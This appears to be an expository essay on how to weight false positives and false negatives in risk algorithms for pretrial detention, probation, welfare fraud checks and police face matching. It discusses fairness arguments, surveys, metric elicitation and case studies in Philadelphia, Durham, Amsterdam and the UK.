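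Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and face arrest. Black residents lived farther away, so their rides cost more. The most efficient plan produced 730 additional appearances and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides reduced the additional appearances to 710. The researchers say there is no single correct choice between these plans, but they object to imposing a fairness formula without considering the trade-offs it creates.

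### One risk threshold can require two score thresholds

Even a court that wants a single standard of risk may need different score cutoffs for different groups. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. As Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, a court that detained everyone with a seven would hold women to a stricter standard than men. A higher cutoff for women, or a separate risk model, would correct this without assuming that detention hurts women more.

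Biased arrest data can create the same problem for race. If heavier policing inflated the estimated risk of Black defendants by a quarter, a score of 25% would represent a true risk of 20%. A court with a 20% threshold would have to set the cutoff at 25% for Black defendants to treat equally risky people the same. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting arrests for violence, which researchers think are less distorted than arrests for minor offenses.

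### Huq's argument from spillover harm

Huq wrote the 2017 proof with four co-authors. Two years later, he argued that it did not settle the question of racial equity because it covered only the immediate harms and benefits of a decision. Under his own test, a policy deepens a minority group's disadvantage if it harms the group more than it helps.

He agrees with his former co-authors that error rates are the wrong thing to equalize, and adds two reasons. An official deciding whether to detain someone cannot know whether that person is a false positive. False positive rates also leave out the damage that correct detentions do to families and neighborhoods.

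Huq's case for separate thresholds rests on the claim that detaining Black suspects does more spillover harm than detaining white suspects. He cites research in which a parent's incarceration was associated with 49% higher infant mortality in Black families and no such increase in white ones. If each detention harms the minority group more but prevents the same amount of harm, detaining members of that group is worthwhile only at a higher risk.

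Suppose each detention does 1 unit of direct harm, whatever the suspect's race, and spillover harm adds 0.2 units for white suspects and 0.8 for Black suspects. If preventing a minor crime is worth 4 units, the risk thresholds for detention are 30% (1.2/4) for white suspects and 45% (1.8/4) for Black suspects.

For serious violent crimes, Huq would keep one threshold, because he thinks spillover harm is negligible next to the harm of a murder or an armed robbery. An economist might doubt that this follows, and the formula supports that doubt. If preventing a serious crime is worth 100 units, the threshold is 1.2% for white defendants and 1.8% for Black defendants. The gap has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 0.6, but the Black threshold is still one and a half times the white one. For a defendant at the threshold, the expected harm of the crime equals the harm of detention, so spillover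 harm matters as much as it does for minor crimes. A better reason for one threshold is that no tool can reliably distinguish a risk of 1.2% from one of 1.8%. But serious violence is rare, and many defendants could have risks in that range.

Huq states two important assumptions. The first is that most crime is intraracial, meaning that offender and victim are of the same race. He needs this assumption because his test compares harms and benefits within one racial group. If half the victims of released Black suspects were not Black, the best threshold for Black people would be too lenient for the population as a whole. A court that only wanted to minimize total harm would not need the assumption, since it would count an injury equally whoever suffered it. Huq's evidence for the assumption concerns violent crime, but he recommends separate thresholds for lesser offenses, such as public order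 offenses, which often have no individual victim.

The second assumption is that the benefits of detention stay the same when the harm it does increases. To show what happens in group C if the benefits change too, the table gives the total harm from errors at two thresholds, under three assumptions about how much harm each error does.

| Cost of wrongful detention and wrongful release | 20% threshold | 33% threshold |
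|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 540 | 740 |
| 2 and 4 | 920 | 840 |
| 2 and 8 | 1,080 | 1,480 |

The higher threshold reduces total harm by 80 units when only wrongful detention is more harmful, but increases it by 400 when wrongful release is also twice as harmful. Black Americans are far more likely than white Americans to be victims of homicide, so the assumption in the third row is a serious possibility for violent crime.

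Huq accepts that the argument could also support a lower threshold for Black suspects. Some Black politicians and police chiefs once supported harsh drug enforcement because they believed it protected their communities. Huq thinks they were wrong about the facts, but writes that if they had been right, the lower threshold would have been justified.

He is less willing to accept the argument that white suspects lose more from detention because they have better-paid jobs. He finds it troubling to use racial inequality as a reason to discount harm to Black people, and he denies that lost income is a good measure of lost welfare. Black families are also less likely to have savings to cover the lost income. A court that measured harm only in lost wages might still reach the conclusion he rejects, so his position depends on how harm is measured as well as how large it is.

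### Zhang and equal standing

Zhang reaches a similar recommendation from a different principle, relational equality, which comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. She argues that the point of equality is for people to relate to one another as equals, rather than to have equal amounts of something. This requires that everyone have certain basic capabilities. People need food, shelter and safety as human beings, an education and a free choice of work as members of an economy, and a vote and a respected voice as citizens.

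Detention damages all of these. It exposes people to violence and illness, disrupts their work, and often keeps them from voting even though they have not lost the right. Zhang argues that in neighborhoods where many residents are already in jail, detention also reduces the capabilities of residents who have never been arrested. A fair risk tool, which Zhang calls an "affirmative" algorithm, would therefore lower the scores of Black defendants.

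Subtracting five points from a score has the same effect as raising a 20% threshold to 25%. However, a judge who sees only the adjusted score doesn't see the original risk estimate. Raising the threshold would achieve Zhang's purpose without changing the estimate.

Zhang thinks correcting biased arrest data would not be enough. Even if a court could foresee every crime, Zhang argues, it should release some Black defendants who would go on to commit minor ones, because detaining them would damage relational equality more than releasing them would. Huq's test could also support releasing them, but Huq would count the minor crimes as a harm to the group. Zhang gives weight to crimes only if they damage people's basic capabilities, and doubts that more shoplifting would do so.

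Her conclusion depends on the extra crimes being mostly minor. She notes that only 1% of defendants released before trial in Washington, D.C., reoffended violently. But this is the average for defendants whom judges chose to release, and a higher threshold would also free people whom the court now considers too risky, who would probably reoffend violently at a higher rate. She also suggests that releasing more people would later offset some of the extra crime, because detention can make people more likely to offend after their trials. She adds that the tool must not lead to the release of so many dangerous people that residents lose their basic sense of safety.

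The principle also seems to support more leniency toward white defendants. If shoplifting does not damage anyone's capabilities, a court can hardly justify jailing a white defendant to prevent it, since jail damages that person's capabilities. To justify different thresholds, Zhang needs some other reason why preventing minor crime matters, one strong enough to outweigh the harm of detaining a white defendant but not the greater harm of detaining a Black one. She leaves that balance between fairness and public safety to local democratic decisions and does not say how far scores should fall. She also says abolishing pretrial detention might be fairer than any algorithm.

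### Counting the people a policy harms

In *Abolition by Algorithm*, the law professor Peter Salib considers much less detention for everyone. He proposes using algorithms to release the lowest-risk people first and continuing until any further release would increase crime. He cites an estimate that an algorithm published in 2018 could reduce pretrial detention by 18.5% to 41.9% without increasing crime.

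Such a policy could make racial proportions worse while sparing many people. To measure this, Salib introduces "bias-impact", the percentage reduction in the number of people who suffer a harmful outcome because of their race. In his example, 33% of a country's 1 million prisoners are Black, compared with 12% of its population. If the fair share is 12%, then 1,000,000 × (33% − 12%) = 210,000 people are in prison because of their race. A new policy cuts the prison population to 100,000, of whom 40% are Black. That leaves 100,000 × (40% − 12%) = 28,000 people in prison because of their race, a reduction of 87%.

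The policy has left 290,000 fewer Black people in prison. It would still count as a step backward on a measure based on shares, since the Black share of prisoners has risen from 33% to 40%. The ratio of the Black imprisonment rate to the rate for everyone else has also risen, from 3.6 to 4.9. If the aim is to reduce harm to Black people, it would be perverse to reject the policy because it helped others slightly more.

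Bias-impact counts people without weighting the harm each one suffers. If imprisonment always does the same harm to a Black prisoner, a weight would multiply both 210,000 and 28,000 by the same amount, and the reduction would still be 87%. If Zhang is right that each detention does more damage where many people are already in jail, harm would fall by more than 87%.

The bias-impact measure can go wrong in other ways. If the country kept every Black prisoner and imprisoned another 1.75 million people of other races, the Black share of prisoners would fall to 12%, which the measure would count as a complete success. Salib's second test, the "Super Difference Principle," would rule this out. It requires a policy to give the worst-off people the best outcome available and to bring the largest total benefit to the group that was most disadvantaged before.

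Groups C and D are a harder case. Suppose judges currently detain half the people at every level of risk, as if at random. They detain 1,000 people and prevent 220 crimes, and the false positive rate is 50% in both groups. An algorithm that detained the riskiest people first could prevent as many crimes with about 533 detentions. The false positive rate would fall to 28% in group C and 13% in group D.

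Both groups would have far fewer wrongful detentions, but their error rates would no longer be equal, as they were under the lottery. Bias-impact would not justify the policy, because by that standard the lottery had no racial bias to reduce. Released members of group C would commit about 17 fewer crimes than before, and released members of group D about 17 more. If most victims belong to the offender's group, the policy would make group D less safe even though total crime would not change.

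Salib's proposal depends on algorithms sorting people much better than judges do, and on courts using the improvement to release more people rather than to prevent more crime. It does not depend on detention harming one group more than another. It also leaves open whether courts should set separate thresholds afterward, since Huq's argument would still apply to the people who remained in jail.

### Race or neighborhood?

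Race is only a rough guide to the spillover harm that Huq and Zhang describe. A higher threshold for Black defendants would benefit a Black defendant from a suburb where few people go to jail, but not a white defendant from a town where many do. Huq mentions in a footnote that a court could sometimes achieve a similar effect by dividing defendants by socioeconomic position. Zhang notes that the argument may apply to other communities with high incarceration rates.

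A threshold based on how many of a defendant's neighbors were already in jail would follow their reasoning more closely and avoid some of the legal trouble an explicitly racial threshold would cause. But the neighborhoods that have the most people in jail often also have the most victims of violence. A court would need to know how much harm detention and violence each do in a neighborhood before it could tell whether the threshold there should be higher, lower or the same.

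## How is the weight of each error measured, and who sets it?

Every classifier gives its errors some weight, even if nobody has measured the harm they do. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, notes that scikit-learn, a popular package for building classifiers, gives every class a weight of 1 unless the user changes it. A developer who keeps that setting treats a wrongful detention as being as bad as a wrongful release, which implies a risk threshold of 50%. Most of the validation reports for risk tools that Russell reviewed give only a measure of overall accuracy. Russell concludes that most justice systems have never said which error is worse or by how much.

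Officials who set the weights have an incentive to get them wrong. Russell notes that needless detentions do many smaller harms to separate people, while a single release that ends in violence can upset a whole community. In an interview for the University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, Megan Stevenson similarly said that a judge who releases someone dangerous may face bad press or lose the job, but nobody can identify the people a judge jailed needlessly. Weights based on judges' decisions may therefore reflect how errors harm judges.

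### Estimating the cost in money

*Toward an Optimal Bail System* (Yang, 2017) divides the costs of pretrial detention into five types: the loss of freedom, wrongful convictions, later consequences for the defendant, effects on other people, and the expense of running jails. The loss of freedom includes lost pay, mental suffering and the risk of injury or death in jail. Dobbie and Yang's estimate of $29,000 per marginal defendant covers only earnings and benefits, so it leaves out much of the harm even to the person detained.

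Turning dollars into a harm weight also requires a judgment about what a dollar is worth to different people. Suppose one defendant earns $5,000 a year and another earns $50,000, and detention costs each a fifth of their annual income. The second defendant loses ten times as many dollars, but under the logarithmic model that Ramnarayan cites for loans, equal percentage losses do equal harm, so the two losses would have the same weight. If detention cost each defendant $1,000 instead, the model would make the poorer defendant's loss about 11 times as harmful. Better wage data could improve the estimate of what each defendant loses, but it couldn't settle which model to use.

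### Trading days in jail against crimes

Surveys can measure harms that have no market price. They traditionally ask people how much they would pay to avoid a harm, but richer people can afford to name higher amounts. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) instead asked people to compare jail with crime directly.

In their online survey, respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between the two, for example between a month in jail and a burglary. If they preferred the month in jail, the next question raised it to a year. After a few choices, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. The survey covered burglary, robbery and serious assault.

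The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. Answers were very consistent across race, gender and social class. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Mayson and Stevenson add that nearly a third of respondents had spent time behind bars or had a loved one who had. Another third had experienced crime themselves or through a loved one. Both groups' medians were almost the same as the overall medians.

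These answers imply very high thresholds for detention. If a month in jail does as much harm as a serious assault, a court should detain someone for a month only if doing so is certain to prevent an assault or something equally bad. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation study of COMPAS in which only 2.5% of the highest-risk defendants were rearrested for a violent offense within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one of those offenses. They conclude that the danger a defendant poses almost never justifies detention before trial.

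That conclusion is fairly robust to undercounting. If police made an arrest for only one violent offense in four, the true rate would be 10%, and the court would still need ten months of detention to prevent one offense. The use of medians is a bigger concern, because calculating total harm requires the average. If 51 people in 100 equated a crime with one day in jail and the other 49 equated it with 30 days, the median would be one day but the average would be about 15.

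The survey also left out murder, rape and domestic violence. According to *PRETRIAL DETENTION and the VALUE OF LIBERTY*, a law school's summary of the article, the researchers thought it meaningless to ask how long someone would stay in jail to avoid being murdered, because nearly everyone would accept a lifetime. Crimes this bad can justify detention even when the risk is very low. If a murder is as bad as 50 years (600 months) in jail, a month's detention is worthwhile for anyone with more than a 1-in-600 chance of committing murder that month. Few defendants are likely to pose even that much risk, but a court would have trouble telling which ones do.

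A decision threshold depends only on how bad detention is compared with crime, so if only direct harm counts, the survey's agreement across races supports using the same threshold for Black and white defendants. But harm-weighted parity depends on how bad detention is for one group compared with the other, which the survey can't measure. If jail and crime were both twice as bad for one group, its members would still give the same answers as everyone else.

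The survey also covers only harm to the person in jail or the victim, so it doesn't test Huq and Zhang's claims about spillover harm. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge this limit in *Choosing Freedom*, published in Inquest, which they wrote with Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth. Bambauer and Roth (2021) had independently developed a similar survey to judge whether prison sentences were out of proportion to the harm of the crimes. Unlike Stevenson and Mayson, they found that women were significantly more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison.

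How people weigh these errors may depend on whether they imagine suffering them. Stevenson said in the interview that she and Mayson avoided asking about "George" going to jail and "Maria" being burgled, because respondents might assume that George deserved jail. Criminal Legal News' *Aversion to Error* describes research in which Americans rated wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals as equally bad. That research was about trials, so it doesn't contradict the jail survey, but a court that based its weights on that research would detain far more people than one that used the survey.

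### Inferring weights from choices between classifiers

Computer scientists have developed a method called metric elicitation, which infers people's weights from their choices. Instead of asking how much worse one error is than another, researchers show someone the results of two classifiers and ask which is better. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ran what they describe as the first test with real people, using cancer diagnosis. They assumed that each person scores a classifier by

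w × TN + (1 − w) × TP

where TN is the share of all patients it correctly clears, TP is the share it correctly flags, and w is the unknown weight. The classifier with the best score flags everyone whose risk of cancer is at least w, so finding the weight is the same as finding the person's preferred threshold. The procedure is:

1. Take five evenly spaced thresholds, starting with the range from 0 to 100%.
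2. Show the person the results for each pair of neighboring thresholds and ask which is better. This takes four comparisons.
3. Keep the half of the range that must contain the preferred threshold.
4. Repeat until the range is less than 5 points wide, and take its midpoint as w.

The procedure takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons. The ten participants were between 25 and 28 and well educated, but their weights varied widely. Six treated a missed cancer as six or seven times as bad as a false alarm, two as about twice as bad, and two as about 31 times as bad. Their preferred thresholds ran from 3% to 36%. All ten knew which error they thought was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse it was.

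The researchers then gave each person 15 more comparisons. For nine of the ten people, the inferred weights predicted at least 87% of the choices. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not compare the method with a simpler one, and any sensible weights may have predicted some of the choices easily. The search is also imprecise at the extremes. For example, a final range of about 3 points around a threshold of 3% is consistent with any ratio from about 20 to 63.

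Even if every answer is accurate, someone has to choose how to combine them. The median participant thought a missed cancer was about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Averaging the ten ratios gives 10.6, while averaging the ten thresholds gives a ratio of about 5.5. Using the median limits the influence of people with extreme views, but it can also mean ignoring a minority who are badly hurt by errors.

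Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, had already extended the method to fairness between groups. They assume that a person judges a classifier by

(1 − λ) × weighted error rates + λ × weighted gaps between groups

where λ is how much the person cares about fairness compared with accuracy. The procedure finds the unknown numbers in three steps:

1. The person compares classifiers with identical error rates in every group. The gaps are zero, so the choices reveal how the person weighs each kind of error.
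2. The person compares classifiers that give everyone in one group the same answer while the error rates in the other group vary. After allowing for the weights from the first step, the researchers can work out the weight of each gap.
3. The person compares classifiers that decide at random for all groups but one. A search like the one for cancer then finds λ.

The procedure recovered weights close to the true ones in simulations with 100 invented respondents for each combination of two to five groups and two to five possible answers. But people would find it exhausting because it requires so many comparisons. If each round halves the range, the researchers' formula implies that reaching the precision used in the simulations takes about 550 comparisons for a yes-or-no decision with two groups, and about 3,600 with five.

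The method also cannot represent the same error hurting one group more. Its penalty depends on the size of the gap between two error rates, so it is always zero when the rates are equal. Someone might think false positive rates of 16% for group A and 24% for group B were fair because detention harms group A more, but they could not build that view into the penalty. A researcher could find that person's harm weights by asking how many wrongful detentions in group B would be as bad as two in group A. An answer of three would imply a weight of 3 for group A and 2 for group B.

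In *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to include considerations such as money and speed, and test their method on synthetic data. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes a related procedure for classifiers that can return several answers when a prediction is uncertain.

### Asking the people affected

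Russell doubts that any calculation can settle the weights. He proposes "courageous conversations" in which agency leaders, front-line workers and people from affected communities would discuss the purpose of each decision and the relative weight of its errors. He also asks whether a false positive harms Black people differently from white people, but leaves the question open.

The people who bear the errors may weigh them differently from everyone else, which is one reason to include them. *Value Cards* (2020), a teaching kit, assigns students roles based on this assumption. The defendant wants fewer false positives, the judge wants accuracy, and the fairness advocate wants smaller gaps between groups. But the kit's designers wrote these preferences into the roles rather than measuring them. Stevenson and Mayson's respondents gave similar answers whether or not they had experience of jail,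 although that experience could be a loved one's. It is therefore still unclear how much the people who bear these errors differ from everyone else in how they weigh them.

Few studies have asked the people a tool affects how to weigh its errors. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) collected people's judgments of fairness using the COMPAS data, but noted that the participants were not people the tool affected and suggested asking inmates instead. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača and Gummadi, 2018) surveyed 576 people about which facts a tool should use to predict crime and found considerable disagreement. The survey did not ask how bad each error was, but people who disagree about the inputs may also disagree about the weights.

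Newer studies give participants more time and control. In *I think this is fair* (2025), people assessed a model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad. Each participant met one-on-one with a researcher, ranked the characteristics that mattered most for fairness, chose a fairness measure for each, and decided how large a departure from perfect fairness to accept. The sessions took nearly two hours on average.

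*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes a workshop where police and community representatives sorted uses of AI by risk. The organizers balanced police and community representatives in each group and changed the groups between sessions. They warn that other participants might have reached different conclusions, and that those who came were willing to work with the police. Some of the communities that policing harms most reject such meetings and would oppose the tools outright, so error weights set in a workshop like this could leave out the strongest objections.

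The workshop also showed that beliefs about facts influence views about harm. Participants could not judge how bad a mistaken identification would be without making assumptions about how the encounter with police might escalate. Two groups with different experiences of the police may weight the same error differently because they expect different consequences. Evidence about those consequences could settle part of the disagreement.

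An agency can also listen to people without using what they say. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents about a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016 to score reports of child maltreatment. Researchers had recorded the concerns of affected families, but none of the documents shows that the designers considered or even rejected those concerns. The documents address whether data about poverty predict maltreatment, but not whether it is right to treat poverty as a risk. For deliberation to set a weight, the agency would have to record the number participants proposed and explain any change to it.

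### What happens if the weights are wrong

Suppose the court in the two-group example uses weights of 3 for group A and 2 for group B, but wrongful detention actually does the same harm in both groups. The false positive rates would be 16% in group A and 24% in group B, so the court would detain innocent members of group B 1.5 times as often as those of group A, without justification. If wrongful detention actually harmed group B more, by a ratio of 3 to 2, the average burden on group B would be 2.25 times the burden on group A, compared with 1.5 times if the false positive rates were equal.

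Keeping the rates equal is also a mistake if the harm is unequal. The table shows the average burden on innocent people in group A as a multiple of the burden in group B.

| Actual harm of one wrongful detention in A, relative to B | Burden with rates of 20% and 20% | Burden with rates of 16% and 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.33 |

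The break-even point is the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22. If one wrongful detention does at least 22% more harm in group A, weights of 3 and 2 bring the burdens closer together than equal rates do. This somewhat supports Ramnarayan's view that even a crude weight can be fairer than none. But the court needs to know which group suffers more and that the difference is not trivial, and the evidence on race and detention does not clearly establish either.

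Mistakes in a decision threshold lack this symmetry. In group C from the earlier example, mistakenly doubling the weight of wrongful detention adds 200 units of harm, while mistakenly leaving it unchanged adds 80. The first mistake is worse because the 400 people between the two thresholds, 20% and 33%, have a 30% risk, which is much closer to 33% than to 20%. A court choosing between uncertain weights should therefore consider how many people each choice would affect and how risky they are.

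### Differences within a group

The ten people in the cancer experiment were similar in age and education, but their ratios differed by a factor of about 17, much more than the difference between 3 and 2. The harm from detention can also vary a lot within a race, since it depends on things like income, age and whether a defendant has children to support.

Suppose a wrongful detention does 4 units of harm to someone with dependants and 1 unit to someone without. In group A, two-thirds of innocent people have dependants, and in group B, one-third do. The average harm is then 3 units in group A and 2 in group B, the same weights as before. A court that used those averages would give someone without dependants in group A more protection than someone with dependants in group B, although detention would do the second person four times as much harm.

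The court could base the rates on dependants instead, for example by wrongly detaining 10% of innocent people with dependants and 30% of those without:

| | Rates based on group (16% and 24%) | Rates based on dependants (10% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful detentions | 288 | 287 |
| Total harm | 672 | 487 |
| Average harm per innocent person, A and B | 0.48 and 0.48 | 0.37 and 0.33 |

Total harm falls by more than a quarter with almost the same number of wrongful detentions, and the averages for the two groups stay close even though the court doesn't consider group membership. But innocent people without dependants are three times as likely to be wrongly in jail. Stricter rules for some people and looser ones for others could also change how many crimes released defendants commit, which the table doesn't include.

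Adding more traits makes the weights more accurate, but as with Ramnarayan's income bands, the data needed grow roughly exponentially. To estimate a false positive rate of 20% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, a court needs about 246 people who did not reoffend. If it divides two groups by traits with three levels each, it needs that many people in every combination:

| Traits | Combinations | People needed who did not reoffend |
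|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | about 1,500 |
| 2 | 18 | about 4,400 |
| 3 | 54 | about 13,300 |
| 5 | 486 | about 120,000 |

ProPublica's data contain 3,283 Black and white defendants who were not arrested again. That would be too few to estimate the error rates once a second trait is added, even if every combination of traits were equally common. Estimating how much detention harms people with each combination would take far more data, since even comparing job losses between two groups would need nearly four million defendants.

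A court could reduce the problem with a formula, such as one that adds a fixed amount of harm for each child. It would then have to estimate one number per trait instead of one per combination of traits. The formula would be wrong if traits interact, for example if losing a parent's income does much more damage in a family with no savings. Ramnarayan would average over traits that make little difference, but the court would still have to decide which ones those are. The researchers who conducted the two jail surveys ask in Inquest whether policymakers should take account of some demographic differences in harm and ignore others.

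## Has any public agency set its system's errors by the harm they do?

Russell found that most justice systems have never said which error is worse, but the leaders of Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department gave researchers a number.

### Philadelphia's cost ratio

In 2005, the department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of the roughly 50,000 people it supervised would commit murder. A typical officer had 150 to 200 cases and saw most people once a month, so the department wanted to concentrate on a small, dangerous group. A false positive would put someone who was not going to kill anyone under closer supervision, while a false negative would leave a future killer on routine monthly appointments.

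Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, describe how they asked officials to compare the two errors. When the researchers pressed for a figure, the officials agreed that a false negative was about ten times as costly as a false positive. The researchers then adjusted the model until it made about ten false positives for every false negative. They tested it on about 33,000 cases that they had not used to build it, counting attempted murder as murder:

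| | Later charged with murder | Not charged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 |

There were 11 false positives for each false negative, which is close to the officials' ratio. However, a ratio between the numbers of errors is different from a ratio between the harms they do. If a missed murderer counts as 10 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, the errors in the table add up to 4,173 units. Flagging nobody would have missed all 345 murderers, for a total of 3,450 units. By the officials' figure, the department would have done better without the forecasts, even if closer supervision prevented every murder by the people flagged.

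If a missed murderer is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 1/11, or a risk of about 9%, for acting on a forecast. Only 6% of the people the model flagged were later charged with murder, so the forecasts would be worth using only if a missed murderer was at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

That higher ratio may be closer to what the officials believed. According to the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance, the officials were comparing someone's death with an unnecessary place in a stricter unit, and a ratio of ten seems low for that comparison. But supervision would not prevent every killing. The officials also saw the main cost of a false positive as the price of extra services, which might be worth providing anyway.

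This leaves out most of the harm to the person under supervision. Berk and colleagues note that people on probation can go to prison for breaking its rules, for instance by missing an appointment. Someone who has to attend more appointments has more chances to miss one.

The department later wanted forecasts of other serious crimes too, and from 2009 it used them to assign every new case to a level of supervision. "High risk" now meant a forecast of murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or sexual crime within two years. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) reports that the leaders again began with a ratio of 10 to 1. The resulting model put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could supervise. Its leaders had calculated that they could handle about 15% of cases at that level, so they accepted a lower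 ratio.

The version the department installed in 2011 made 11,700 false positives and 4,468 false negatives in the data used to build it, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. It flagged 15.7% of cases, with a false positive rate of 11% and a false negative rate of 39%.

The leaders changed the weight from 10 to 2.6 because of the number of probation officers. A missed robbery is less serious than a missed murder, so a lower weight than in the murder forecasts would make sense, but that doesn't explain this change, because they chose both numbers for the same broader group of crimes. If the department had hired more officers, it would have weighted its errors differently even though they did the same harm.

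Staffing also affected which crimes counted as serious. Barnes and Hyatt explain that adding burglary and simple assault would have enlarged the high-risk group. The department would then have needed a shorter forecast period, a lower cost ratio, or both.

The department used one ratio for everyone. The 2009 murder model used race as a predictor, and the later models used zip codes and neighborhood demographics, so errors could easily have differed by race. But the published counts combine all races and do not show how the choice of ratio affected each group.

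### Durham's custody tool

Geoffrey Barnes, who worked on both Philadelphia projects, also helped write about the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which police in Durham, England, used to advise custody officers. Suspects HART rated moderate risk could qualify for Checkpoint, a program meant to reduce reoffending without prosecution. A suspect wrongly rated high risk could therefore lose the chance to avoid court, and an officer given a wrongly low rating could underestimate the danger a suspect posed to others.

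Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, argue that police forces should have to justify any tool that takes extra precautions against false negatives. They also report that, in nearly 15,000 custody cases from 2013 that its developers had not used to build it, HART missed 47% of the people who turned out to be high risk, compared with 27% in the original data. Officials who choose a balance between errors when they build a model may get a very different one when they use it.

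### Amsterdam's attempt to share out wrongful investigations

Officials in Amsterdam paid more attention to the person who suffers the error. They developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. When it flagged an application, an investigator could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home. A false positive could therefore put someone through a stressful, needless investigation, while a false negative could cost the city money by letting through an application that contained mistakes.

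The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its documentation, and the city ran tests for the journalists on data that it could not legally release. The first version produced these results:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
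| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose to equalize the second row, which it called the false positive share, because it had considered what a needless investigation does to people and wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the last row because it thought that row measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

As with detention, the size of the gap depends on whom you average over. The city averaged over all applicants, which makes the gap look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to receive a false positive, but among people who needed no investigation, they were 70% more likely. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applications deserved investigation. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who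 needed no investigation would still have been about 31% more likely to face one than a Dutch applicant who needed none.

Those percentages also depend on caseworkers' judgments about what deserved investigation, which the city admitted were partly subjective. If caseworkers were more suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, some of the model's apparent successes would be false positives.

The city's first model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the rest, it did the opposite. After the change, the model wrongly flagged the two groups at nearly equal rates.

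The improvement did not extend to full-time parents. Their false positive rate was already higher than that of other applicants, and the gap widened. Even so, the City of Amsterdam said in the Dutch register of government algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The city then used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although one of the city's main aims had been to reduce them. Investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. In late November, the city shelved the project.

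Lighthouse Reports had a better explanation for the extra investigations than for the reversal in bias. More than half of the past cases used for training were labeled as deserving investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city kept a threshold of 0.56, which was probably too low for ordinary applications.

As a rough calculation, suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of new applications deserved investigation, and that the two sets were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 56 to 44 in the training data. Multiplying those odds by 7/93 to allow for the lower base rate gives a probability of about 9%. Investigating everyone with a 9% risk makes sense only if missing a bad application is about ten times as harmful as investigating a good one, so the city may have given very little weight to harm to applicants, even though it set out to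 protect them.

The journalists relied on the city to run their tests, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. They saw no sign that the city had altered the numbers, which broadly matched its internal reports.

### British police and the threshold for a face match

Police across the United Kingdom can compare a photo of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photos. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 of these searches a month. The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and the police can set a minimum score for the matches it returns.

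A false match mainly affects someone whose photo is in the database, because the police may treat that person as a suspect. A missed match can leave a crime unsolved and its victim, or a future victim, unprotected. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also loses some correct ones.

Government scientists tested the software for the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), using photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The table shows how often the software found a person who was in the database, and how often it returned someone else when the person was not. The false match rates are grouped by the person in the search photo, but the people wrongly matched usually belong to the same group.

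| Threshold | Correct match found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

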